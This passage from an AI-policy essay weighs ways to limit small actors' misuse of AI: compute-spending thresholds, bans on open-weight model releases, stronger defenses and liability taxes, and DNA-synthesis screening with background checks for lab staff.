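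A spending test avoids some questions about what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it uses to generate practice data, to restart a failed run, or to run a model that keeps learning after release. A company could choose answers that keep its model just below the threshold, so regulators would have to audit its training. A company couldn't evade a spending test by splitting a run, but it might by splitting itself into affiliates, so the law would have to count their spending together.

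Rules for whole companies can also cover matters not tied to a particular model, such as how a company protects its secret methods. If those methods leak, small actors can gain a capability sooner.

Such a law wouldn't bind the small group, a decentralized project with no owner, or a foreign company beyond the government's reach. It would also miss specialized systems that never come near the frontier. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that national security risks don't rise in proportion to the compute used to train frontier language models, because adversaries can obtain weaponizable capabilities in task-specific ways.

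A government could instead regulate the decision to publish a model's weights. Plan A would stop companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030. This would not require searching anyone's computer, because companies would have stopped making the models. Few companies would be affected. According to Astral Codex Ten, most open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, so a US rule against offering them would achieve little, while a Chinese rule against producing them would achieve a lot. The post also expresses doubt that companies will keep giving away models that cost $10 billion to train.

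Restricting releases would affect small actors most. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of open-weight releases, starts from the observation that well-resourced actors often have substitutes for a withheld model and others don't. Withholding therefore preserves well-resourced actors' lead, and it slows down a hospital that wants to look for flaws in its own software as well as a small criminal group. Releasing the model narrows the gap between small and large actors but can still raise the total risk, because everyone becomes more capable. Which effect is larger depends on how well each side turns a model into harm or protection.

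A ban on releases would not affect models that are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and thieves might steal the weights that companies keep private.

### Stronger defenses

Defenses are useful even when nobody knows who the attacker is. A software update protects a company from a criminal gang, a teenager, or anyone who obtained a model that the rules failed to contain. Defenses also don't depend on dangerous capabilities staying expensive, though they have to be ready before attackers get those capabilities.

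Nielsen doubts that the market will supply enough protection, since many of the benefits go to people who don't pay for it. For example, someone who buys protection against a disease also protects their neighbors. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause, including harm from open-source models they release. A company that knew it would pay for later damage would have a reason to test a model more carefully before releasing it. The tax would work badly against small or anonymous developers, and Nielsen expects such groups to do substantial harm.

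Defense can also cost more than attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites cheap drones in Ukraine, which gave their first users an advantage until both sides had them. By then, defenders had to spend heavily to stop cheap weapons, and a study from the French institute Ifri judged this exchange unfavorable to them. AI-assisted hacking could put organizations that update their systems slowly at a similar disadvantage. Some weapons may have no good defense at any price, and Bostrom suspects this is true of nuclear bombs.

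### Controls on physical inputs

Biological weapons are the strongest case for controlling inputs, because an attacker needs physical materials that no model can supply. Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He suggests this as a partial protection that doesn't depend on universal surveillance. The rule would restrict what people may own, but few people outside laboratories would miss such specialized equipment.

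These suppliers face a problem much like structuring. A customer who knows that a company checks orders for dangerous sequences can split such a sequence among several companies, so that none of them sees enough to recognize it. DNA is more like cash than a training run is, because an order is easy to divide and the buyer can put the parts together afterwards without keeping distant sites in contact for months. The main obstacle is laboratory skill, which AI advice may gradually make less scarce.

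Suppliers can respond as banks do, by identifying customers, checking smaller orders and comparing records. They would face the same difficulty as cloud providers, since competitors have reasons not to share customer lists and a front can order under several names. However, these checks would burden far fewer people than banking rules do, because most people never order DNA. Unlike a person with $9,000 in cash, a buyer with no link to a university or company would stand out.

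Screening orders does nothing about cyberattacks, whose only physical requirements are a computer and an internet connection. It also misses laboratory workers who already have access to a dangerous pathogen. To address that threat, Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in certain biology labs. He expects that only such specialists will be able to use a dangerous new technique at first, perhaps for several years. During that time, closer screening of job applicants could reduce the risk while governments prepare other measures. These measures watch individuals, but only those who choose particular jobs.
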